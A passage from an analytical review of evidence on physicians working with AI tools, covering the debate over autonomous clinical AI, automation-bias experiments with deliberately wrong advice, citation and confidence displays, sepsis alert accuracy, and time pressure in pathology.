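Consulting the AI also made some answers worse. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. A sample of 58 cases also showed a version of the overlap problem. When the physician went first, the AI received her answers along with the case, and its supposedly independent list contained all three of her diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A physician who sees her own ideas returned to her may take them as confirmation, and nearly all the participants said that the AI's suggestions had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Withholding the physician's answers until the AI has produced its own list would be an easy way to reduce this problem.

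### Can a physician's oversight make care worse?

In August 2026, JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, which argues that physicians will soon make AI-assisted care worse by staying involved. It claims that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. It also argues that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than the two together, because people overrule it when they shouldn't. Emanuel and his co-authors expect physicians' skills to decline as they rely on AI, which would make them worse at supervising it.

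Their main evidence for the effect of oversight is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), an analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), adding AI improved people's results when they were better than the AI to begin with, but adding people to a better AI made its results worse. This would be expected if people can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, as in the earlier 100-case example, where the doctor with advice scored slightly below the tool alone.

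The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which, as quoted in Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. This finding is weaker than the essay's claim, because a team that only matches the AI has not made its results worse. Everett and colleagues report the same kind of result.

Much of the other evidence compares AI with physicians in conditions that don't resemble their work. In one study, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In another, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Medical Economics describes one trial with real patients, in which people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median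 of 15 days with an AI system that adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. That result is impressive, but the task was narrow and had a measurable target, so it is weak evidence of how well AI would diagnose a new patient.

The essay's use of old evidence is also selective. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that Emanuel and his co-authors dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet some of their favourable examples come from models that have also been replaced. The objection is reasonable in that newer models are likely to do better, but it means neither set of studies measures current performance well. Two of the four authors also have commercial interests in the question. One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested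 in that company and in OpenAI.

According to the essay, radiology is an exception where people and AI work best together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Agarwal and colleagues' results only partly fit this view. Their AI beat most of the radiologists, but the radiologists were better on cases where its prediction was uncertain, and using both on the same case seldom helped. It may be more useful to ask which cases AI is better on than whether it is better than physicians in general.

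John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Many people would not, but their preference doesn't show which arrangement is more accurate.

There are better arguments for keeping the physician in charge. She may have information that never reaches the AI, but most of these studies use written cases, which give her no chance to discover it. Good results on separate tasks may also not mean good care overall. *Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 perspective article, cites a Stanford study in which combining the best individual AI agents reduced diagnostic accuracy from 77.4% to 67.7%. Average accuracy can also hide rare but disastrous mistakes. A physician who slightly lowers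 the average by overruling good advice might still be worth having if she prevents a few deaths, though that would need evidence. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji adds that medicine's decades of experience with improving the quality of care are a reason to be cautious about the essay's prediction.

Evidence from actual care is scarce and hard to interpret. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) studied radiologists using AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When a radiologist had overruled the AI to diagnose a clot, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the AI. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment could also have cleared some of the clots, and patients who had a second scan may differ from those who didn't.

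A direct test would randomly assign patients to AI alone or to AI with a physician who could overrule it, and compare the two groups' health. It would need enough patients to detect rare serious errors. Medical Economics reports that liability, regulation and payment rules currently limit testing of AI alone in live care.

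## Physicians given wrong advice by an AI system

When a doctor has the final say, an AI's mistake usually reaches a patient only if the doctor accepts it. Doctors now have many chances to do so. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 JAMA study of OpenEvidence, a platform that uses language models to answer clinical questions and cites published studies. About 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners sent it about 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265.

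Just over half of the queries (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions. Physicians asked about treatment and management (33.1% of queries) far more than diagnosis (13.9%), although experiments on wrong advice have mostly tested diagnosis. According to Arab 48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026), the share of queries outside the physician's own specialty ranged from 35% for cancer and blood specialists to 88% for emergency physicians. The emergency figure may partly reflect how the researchers sorted the queries, because a question about a heart attack could count as cardiology. But doctors are least able to recognize bad advice when they work outside their own field, which is also where good advice would help them most.

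TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* adds that 61.8% of physicians' queries came from those within ten years of graduating from medical school. It also notes that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data but did not fund the research. Usage records can't show whether the answers were right or whether doctors followed them.

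The accuracy of these tools is also disputed. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* mentions a June 2026 study in which general-purpose models could outperform OpenEvidence and a similar product on several medical benchmarks. OpenEvidence rejected the study's methods. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that most evaluations use hypothetical or exam-style questions instead of questions doctors actually ask.

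### Errors planted in three cases out of six

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave physicians wrong advice to see what they would do with it. The study included 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically.

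The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and conventional resources. Half had access to ChatGPT's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three physician graders, who did not know which version each participant had received, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

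| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the drop on the three with errors. If scores on the other three were unaffected, that drop was twice as large, about 23 points before adjustment and 28 after.

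Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so. Making a tool optional therefore doesn't protect doctors from its errors.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the flawed advice lowered performance by inducing automation bias. They may be right, but their trial can't establish this because no group worked without AI. Suppose a physician would score 60% on a case alone and 85% with correct advice. If she receives wrong advice, spots the error and ignores it, she will score 60%, which is 25 points lower than with correct advice even though she did not over-rely on the AI. Only a score below 60% would show that the advice had misled her. Over-reliance probably caused some of the drop in the trial, but the loss of useful help may also have contributed.

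The trial had no untrained group, so it also doesn't show that AI training is useless. Errors in half the cases are more than most doctors would tolerate from a tool they used every day. Physicians who noticed one error may have become suspicious of the rest, so doctors using a usually reliable tool might be easier to mislead.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, described earlier, physicians answered each question before seeing the language model's advice, so it is possible to tell whether wrong advice misled them or merely failed to help. The advice made them more accurate overall, but they adopted only about two-thirds of the correct advice when their first answer was wrong, and they followed about a third of the wrong advice when their first answer was right.

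Physicians abandoned 23 right answers, 17 of them after the model had given a wrong one. In the other six cases, the model had presumably agreed with the answer the physician dropped, so some changes of mind had little to do with following advice.

The tool, CORA, searched clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then displayed the passages behind its answer. Before giving their final answers, physicians had to judge whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer. Their behaviour differed sharply depending on that judgement.

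| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had reasonable grounds to pay attention to the citations. On 192 questions that three physicians had each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But apparent support is a poor guide to whether to override the tool. The table covers 219 disagreements in which one side was right. CORA was right in 84% of those with apparent support (121 of 144) and 67% of those without it (50 of 75). Someone who followed CORA only when a passage seemed supportive would have been right in 146 of the 219 cases, compared with 171 for someone who always followed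 it. The physicians were right in 141.

The physicians lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They failed to adopt 61 correct answers and accepted 17 wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues regard abandoning a correct answer as the more dangerous mistake. This view has some merit, since those patients would have been better off if the doctor had not used the tool. But a patient whose doctor rejects a correct diagnosis is just as badly off.

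It is less certain that the citations caused physicians to follow the wrong advice. The researchers did not vary the citations, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer persuasive may have rated the cited passages more favorably. The 35% figure is also based on only 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it or merely cover the same topic.

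Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* relays an NBC News interview with an emergency physician who said she usually clicks through to the cited papers. That is a good habit, but it may not be enough. The physicians who used CORA saw the passages with relevant sentences highlighted and had to judge every passage. A passage about the right disease and drug can seem to prove an answer that it doesn't establish.

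OpenEvidence now grades each paper it cites from A to D for quality, certainty and relevance. This should help doctors notice when a recommendation depends on animal studies. It could also worsen the problem in the CORA study if an A next to a rigorous review makes doctors less likely to ask whether the review supports the answer.

### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

Doctors might learn to distrust a faulty tool if they could see what happened to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 people who said they worked as doctors.

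Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients, one at a time, all with the same invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

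The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, and the researchers took the difference, 50, as the correct rating. In the second, 70% recovered both with and without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
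| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The labels affected both how doctors treated patients and what they thought they had learned from the treatment. In the first experiment, doctors gave the drug to about ten more of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients than of the "low sensitivity" patients, which would mean about five more recoveries. Real patients labeled "low sensitivity" would have missed a useful treatment because of a classification error.

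The doctors' own decisions also made the labels look accurate. Based on the averages, about 65% of "high sensitivity" patients in the first experiment would have recovered, compared with 48% of "low sensitivity" patients, because more of the "high sensitivity" patients got the drug. To discover that the labels were inaccurate, a doctor had to compare only the patients she had treated, who recovered at the same rate whatever their label.

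That comparison was weaker evidence than it sounds. The average doctor treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, so the two recovery rates would often differ by 15 points by chance. After 60 patients, a doctor who initially believed the AI would have had some reason to doubt it, but not enough to conclude that the labels meant nothing. Vinas and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have been sensible to defer to the system. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease, the drug or whether anyone had validated the AI.

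The doctors' ratings are harder to excuse in the second experiment. The average doctor treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and the two groups recovered equally often. This is enough evidence to rule out a 50-point increase in recovery from the drug, yet the doctors' ratings averaged 57. They may have paid little attention to the untreated patients. In both experiments, their ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some may even have thought they were being asked for that percentage. But that can't explain why they gave lower ratings for "low sensitivity" patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

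It is unclear how much the AI contributed to these results. An earlier version of the experiments produced similar results in lay volunteers who were not told the labels came from an AI, and neither version included a group that saw no labels. In the first experiment, doctors who thought the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely, which is another reason to measure reliance by behaviour instead of stated trust.

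Doctors would probably learn less from real patients. The doctors in this study saw 60 outcomes in one sitting, each right after the decision, and every patient had the same disease.

### Telling doctors when to doubt the tool

If doctors can't easily tell when a tool is wrong, a warning could help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning system with 72 physicians who, like those in the earlier trial, had received AI training. The trial again used six written cases, with deliberate errors in the advice for three of them. This time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1, and both groups had access to the flawed advice.

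Along with the advice, one group of physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light, based on the average assessment of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't show which kind of information helped, because every physician received both or neither. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because it could single out the three flawed cases, whereas the benchmark figure was the same for all six. But a benchmark figure lower than the physicians expected could have made them check everything more carefully, and that alone might have raised their scores because half of the advice was wrong. Or a high figure could have made them more trusting, in which case the traffic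 light had to counteract that effect. Separating the effects would take four groups: one given neither kind of information, one only the benchmark figure, one only the traffic light, and one both.

The 7.6 points are also an average over all six cases, so they don't show whether the physicians became better at resisting wrong advice, more willing to accept correct advice, or both.

The traffic light may not work as well on errors that researchers did not insert. It is in effect a second opinion from three other models, which can probably spot an inserted error more easily than one they would make themselves. If all the models have learned the same outdated guideline, the light will be green when the advice is wrong. The same problem arises when a radiologist and an AI mistake the same harmless shadow for disease.

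A simpler approach is to ask doctors to judge the advice themselves. In the small Japanese study described earlier, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto and colleagues asked half of the physicians, for each case, whether the AI's list of ten diagnoses included the correct one. Asking this question did not improve diagnosis, and the physicians' judgements about the lists were right only 61.5% of the time.

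Most of the physicians' mistakes came from accepting lists that lacked the correct diagnosis. Half of the lists included it, and the physicians recognised this in 87 of 100 judgements. When it was missing, they noticed in only 36 of 100. The question gave them a reason to doubt the list, but they had three minutes per case and no information about the AI's performance on which to base a doubt. Being asked may even have made them trust the AI more. Afterwards, they estimated its accuracy at 72.5%, while the physicians who had not been asked estimated it at 45%. With ten people in each group, this difference was not statistically significant.

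Many AI systems could display their own confidence without needing three extra models. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied how people respond to such displays. They asked 184 lay volunteers to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a simulated AI's answer marked as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles, it was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven, it was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The other five answers were marked as medium confidence.

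Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched its own accuracy, but by only 2 when it did not. People were more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI gave a wrong one with high confidence. When the AI gave a correct answer with low confidence, people rejected it more often than they accepted it, so an underconfident tool can lose much of the benefit of its accuracy.

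Fregosi and colleagues' experiment is about discrimination, or whether the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. They call the two kinds of display "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but in the usual sense these terms apply to a set of answers, not a single one. An AI that is 90% confident on each of ten cases and wrong on one of them is perfectly calibrated, yet they would count its one wrong answer as miscalibrated.

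The experiment also mixed both kinds of display in one session, so it can't show how people would respond over time to a tool whose confidence was consistently informative or consistently useless. The participants were not clinicians and the task was not medical, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a doctor who has her own reasons to favour a diagnosis.

### The doctor's side of the comparison

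These interventions all concerned the tool's accuracy and didn't tell doctors how accurate their own judgments were, so they can't show whether calibration feedback would help doctors resist wrong advice.

A doctor who overestimates her own accuracy may reject advice she should have taken, even if the rating next to it is very accurate, as in the earlier 100-case example.

The physicians who used CORA never learned whether any of its answers were correct or how well they had done alone. If they had known that CORA was right more often than they were, they might have accepted more of the 61 correct answers they passed up. They might also have accepted more wrong answers than the 17 they did, because knowing the overall scores would give them a reason to defer to CORA on every question, including those they had right.

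A doctor's accuracy also varies between subjects, probably more than one overall score would suggest. An emergency physician may judge chest pain very well and rashes poorly, and judging by the usage figures, doctors often consult a language model about matters outside their specialty. A record of her accuracy would also take longest to build on those subjects. If she saw a particular kind of rash three times a year and learned the final diagnosis in only one of those cases, she would need ten years to collect ten results.

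## Sepsis alerts and decisions under time pressure

Unlike a language model, which a doctor chooses when to consult, a sepsis alert appears unprompted, often while she is busy with another patient. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which inflammation damages the patient's own organs. In the United States it accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospitalizations a year, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). If that increase is relative and compounds hourly, a three-hour delay would raise a 10% risk of death to about 11.2%, or roughly one extra death for every 80 patients. But treating every suspected case would mean giving antibiotics and intravenous fluids to many people who don't need them.

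### What the software watches and what the clinician does

Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. That version is a logistic regression, the same kind of equation that Sieck and Arkes gave their students. Every 15 minutes it scores each patient from 0 to 100, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alert. The second version, from 2022, uses a large set of decision trees instead. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and the drugs a patient has received.

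The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, also learned its warning signs from past patients' records. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how doctors respond to a TREWS alert. The doctor opens a page that lists the measurements behind the alert, with stars beside the most influential ones. She then confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until she knows more. She can order treatment from the same page.

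Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed hospital. Clinicians liked being able to check an alert at the bedside. The developers had set the system, at clinicians' request, to wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. This made alerts easier to verify but reduced the early warning they gave. The clinicians had little time to explore features such as the stars.

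### One thousand patients

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites its sensitivity and positive predictive value: 33% of sepsis cases triggered an alert, and 12% of alerts were correct.

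Out of 1,000 patients, 70 would have sepsis, and the model would flag 23 of them and miss 47. If those 23 make up 12% of all alerts, there would be about 193 alerts, of which 170 would be false. Of the 930 patients without sepsis, 760 would therefore trigger no alert, a specificity of about 82%.

An alert therefore raises a patient's chance of sepsis only from 7% to 12%. The absence of an alert changes it even less, lowering it to about 6% (47 of the 807 patients without an alert have sepsis).

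Epic had reported much better results. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who accepted Epic's analysis but objected to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. He considered these codes too imprecise to show when sepsis began.

The second version is better but still produces false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The study compared sites at the threshold where the model caught 60% of cases. The table converts the results from two sites to the same scale.

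| Per 1,000 patients | Version 1, 2021 study | Version 2, University of Michigan | Version 2, MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 41 | 18 |
| Patients with an alert | 193 | 189 | 54 |
| Correct alerts | 23 | 25 | 11 |
| False alerts | 170 | 164 | 43 |
| Missed cases | 47 | 16 | 7 |

The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the first column isn't strictly comparable with the others. In a fairer comparison, using the same patients and the same sensitivity, 13% to 26% of the second version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the first's, depending on the site.

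The number of missed cases for version 2 is also too low. The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable that early. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Without the exclusion, about 59 patients in 1,000 would have had sepsis, and the model would have given a usable warning for only 25 of them. Many of the others are already ill when they arrive, so doctors may recognise them without help.

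In August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

### When dismissing an alert is reasonable

Clinicians reject or ignore most alerts from many systems. Henry and colleagues cite typical response rates of 6% to 45%. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. Researchers often attribute such figures to alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because alerts are so frequent and mostly false.

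The dismissal rate alone does not show whether a doctor is under-relying on the tool. Because 88% of the first version's alerts were wrong, a doctor with perfect judgement would dismiss 88% of them. Of the 193 alerts in the example, she would confirm only the 23 correct ones. A tired colleague who confirmed 23 at random would have the same dismissal rate, but he would be under-relying on the tool, because on average he would confirm only about three of the correct alerts and dismiss the other 20.

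The 13% figure doesn't show whether clinicians left an alert unopened or dismissed it after looking at the patient. Even leaving some alerts unopened can be defensible. With the first version, a doctor would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and that time might do more good for a patient who was visibly deteriorating.

Some correct alerts also give clinicians no new information. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor could start treating a patient for infection and then receive a warning that resulted partly from her own order. The 2026 commentary reports that the model's performance fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These percentages appear to be areas under the curve, in which case 53% is close to guessing.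 The second version did better, with an area under the curve still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

Repeated alerts make the burden worse than the table suggests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that 14.5% of the second version's alerts were correct when each hospitalization counted once, or about six false alarms for each correct alert. When every score counted separately, there were about 24 false alarms for each correct alert. One physician told Henry and colleagues that the alert TREWS replaced was "irritating" because it kept prompting him to repeat a blood test, even after he had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces the number of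 alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

To measure under-reliance, a hospital would need to know how often clinicians dismissed correct alerts about patients nobody was treating yet. A drop in the overall dismissal rate could just mean that doctors had become less critical of the alerts.

### Faster answers and fewer deaths

Clinicians responded to TREWS far more often. Across 469,419 encounters at five hospitals, the system generated 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them. There were about 67 alerts, 60 evaluations and 23 confirmed cases per 1,000 encounters. But many evaluations came too late to be most useful. Clinicians evaluated only 53% of alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours.

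Clinicians' confirmations aren't an independent measure of the alerts' accuracy, because an alert may have influenced the diagnosis. Retrospective criteria identified sepsis in about 21 of every 1,000 encounters, and Henry and colleagues report a sensitivity of 82%. About 17 alerts should therefore have been correct, but clinicians confirmed about 23. They may have accepted some false alarms, or recognised real cases that the criteria missed.

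The main evidence that TREWS saves lives comes from *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams and colleagues, 2022). According to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, mortality among sepsis patients was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody evaluated it in that time. The 2026 commentary calls this study a trial, but the researchers observed which patients' alerts were answered promptly and did not assign patients to that group.

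Patients whose alerts went unanswered may have been at greater risk for other reasons. Freethink gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which could be slow to answer alerts and slow to do everything else. In a hypothetical hospital, two wards have 100 sepsis alerts each, one per patient. The well-staffed ward answers 80 promptly, and 10% of its patients die. The overstretched ward answers 20 promptly, and 15% of its patients die. If answering an alert makes no difference to anyone, 11 of the 100 patients with prompt answers die (8 + 3), compared with 14 of the 100 without (2 + 12), so mortality is still 21% lower with a prompt answer.

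The bias can also make a real benefit look smaller than it is, if doctors respond fastest to the sickest patients. Adams and colleagues adjusted for as many differences as they could, but patient records are unlikely to show others, such as how busy the nurse was at the time.

Randomly assigning alerts to hospitals, wards or patients would avoid this problem. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial in Thailand that randomized groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60% without it. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, though faster antibiotics don't necessarily lead to fewer deaths.

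*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies that reported deaths and found a 19% lower risk of death where departments used alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). This too is an association, and the systems varied across studies, so it doesn't establish that any particular system works.

No randomized trial of TREWS itself appears to have followed. Wong, Currey and colleagues list it among the models with generally higher published accuracy than the second version of Epic's sepsis model, but they did not test the two on the same patients.

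When Henry and colleagues asked clinicians in the interviews what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, some wanted evidence from trials. Others said they would need to see an alert dismissed and the patient later diagnosed with sepsis. Such cases are outcome feedback, but a few memorable ones could mislead clinicians. A doctor who remembers one dismissed alert that was correct may forget the many that were false, and start treating patients who don't need it.

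### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

The effects of time pressure on a busy ward are hard to separate from those of poor staffing, sicker patients and a bad tool. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues therefore varied the time limit directly in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). They asked 28 pathology staff, including pathologists and trainees, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells.

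The participants first judged the images alone. Two weeks later they judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model that was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
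| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct answers overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those overturned answers | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. They counted automation bias when a participant who had been right alone was then wrong with the help of an incorrect AI. The rate of automation bias was the same with and without the time limit.

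They conclude that time pressure instead made automation bias more severe, because the overturned answers were further from the truth. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only 19 such answers in each condition and the errors varied widely. If the answers are treated as independent, the difference of 8.4 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to 21, so it could easily be chance. So few cases also can't rule out a moderate change in the rate.

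The 7% is a share of all estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant was wrong to begin with, so the risk of abandoning a correct answer when the AI was wrong must have been higher. Although the AI reduced the average error, participants who crossed the 25% line to agree with it were wrong to do so 38 times and right 29 times. An aid can therefore make estimates more accurate on average while making the decisions based on them slightly worse.

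There is better evidence that participants moved closer to the AI when rushed, but it has a weakness too. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a variation on the weight of advice:

Reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI's estimate| + |final − first|)

The average score rose from 0.49 without a time limit to 0.55 with one, a statistically significant difference. But the formula ignores the direction of a change. For example, a pathologist might first estimate 20% when the AI's figure is 40%. If she settles on 30%, her score is 0.5, the same as her weight of advice. If she ignores the AI and happens to answer 10% the second time, her weight of advice is −0.5, but her score is still 0.25. The formula therefore counts ordinary inconsistency as reliance, and people are probably less consistent when they have ten seconds.

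Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same experiment with a regression that predicts the participant's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight as the participant's own, and more weight under time pressure. This method accounts for direction, but it can still overstate reliance because all three estimates depend on the same image. The AI's estimate would help predict a pathologist's second estimate even if she had never seen it, and would help more when her first estimate was hurried and so less accurate. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the apparent reliance arose this way.

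The 2026 analysis also found that participants who had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. It did not establish whether the confident participants were right to do so.

Earlier experiments on time pressure have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended less. Both results are plausible, since a rushed person may copy the tool's answer to save effort or ignore it because reading it takes time. The pathologists only had to glance at a number, so copying was easy. A doctor who receives a sepsis alert has to open a page and perhaps visit the patient, so the same pressure may lead her to ignore it. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that real deadlines come from the volume of work, not from a countdown on each image.

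### When the software withholds its answer

If rushed clinicians can't check every output, one solution is selective prediction, which hides the outputs most likely to be wrong. Developers usually evaluate it by assuming that when the software withholds a prediction, clinicians decide as they would without AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of these. For each case, they estimated how likely each condition was and chose treatments. They judged the first three cases alone and the next six with an AI that scored each condition separately.

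The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's scores and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were probably wrong. They used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. They hid every wrong score and enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the total, so the filter was far better than any a hospital could buy. The results below cover only the conditions for which the filter would hide the score.

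| | No AI | AI's score shown | AI's score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left untreated despite having it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

(The rows come from separate statistical models, so they don't combine exactly.)

Wrong scores reduced accuracy by 12 points, and withholding the scores restored about five of those points. Unnecessary treatment returned to its original level, but missed treatment stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

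The study's conclusion that withholding predictions increases missed treatment is true only in comparison with the cases that clinicians judged alone. Clinicians always judged those cases first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could have contributed to the increase. The more reliable comparison, between the two randomly assigned groups, shows that withholding bad scores reduced unnecessary treatment and made almost no difference to missed treatment.

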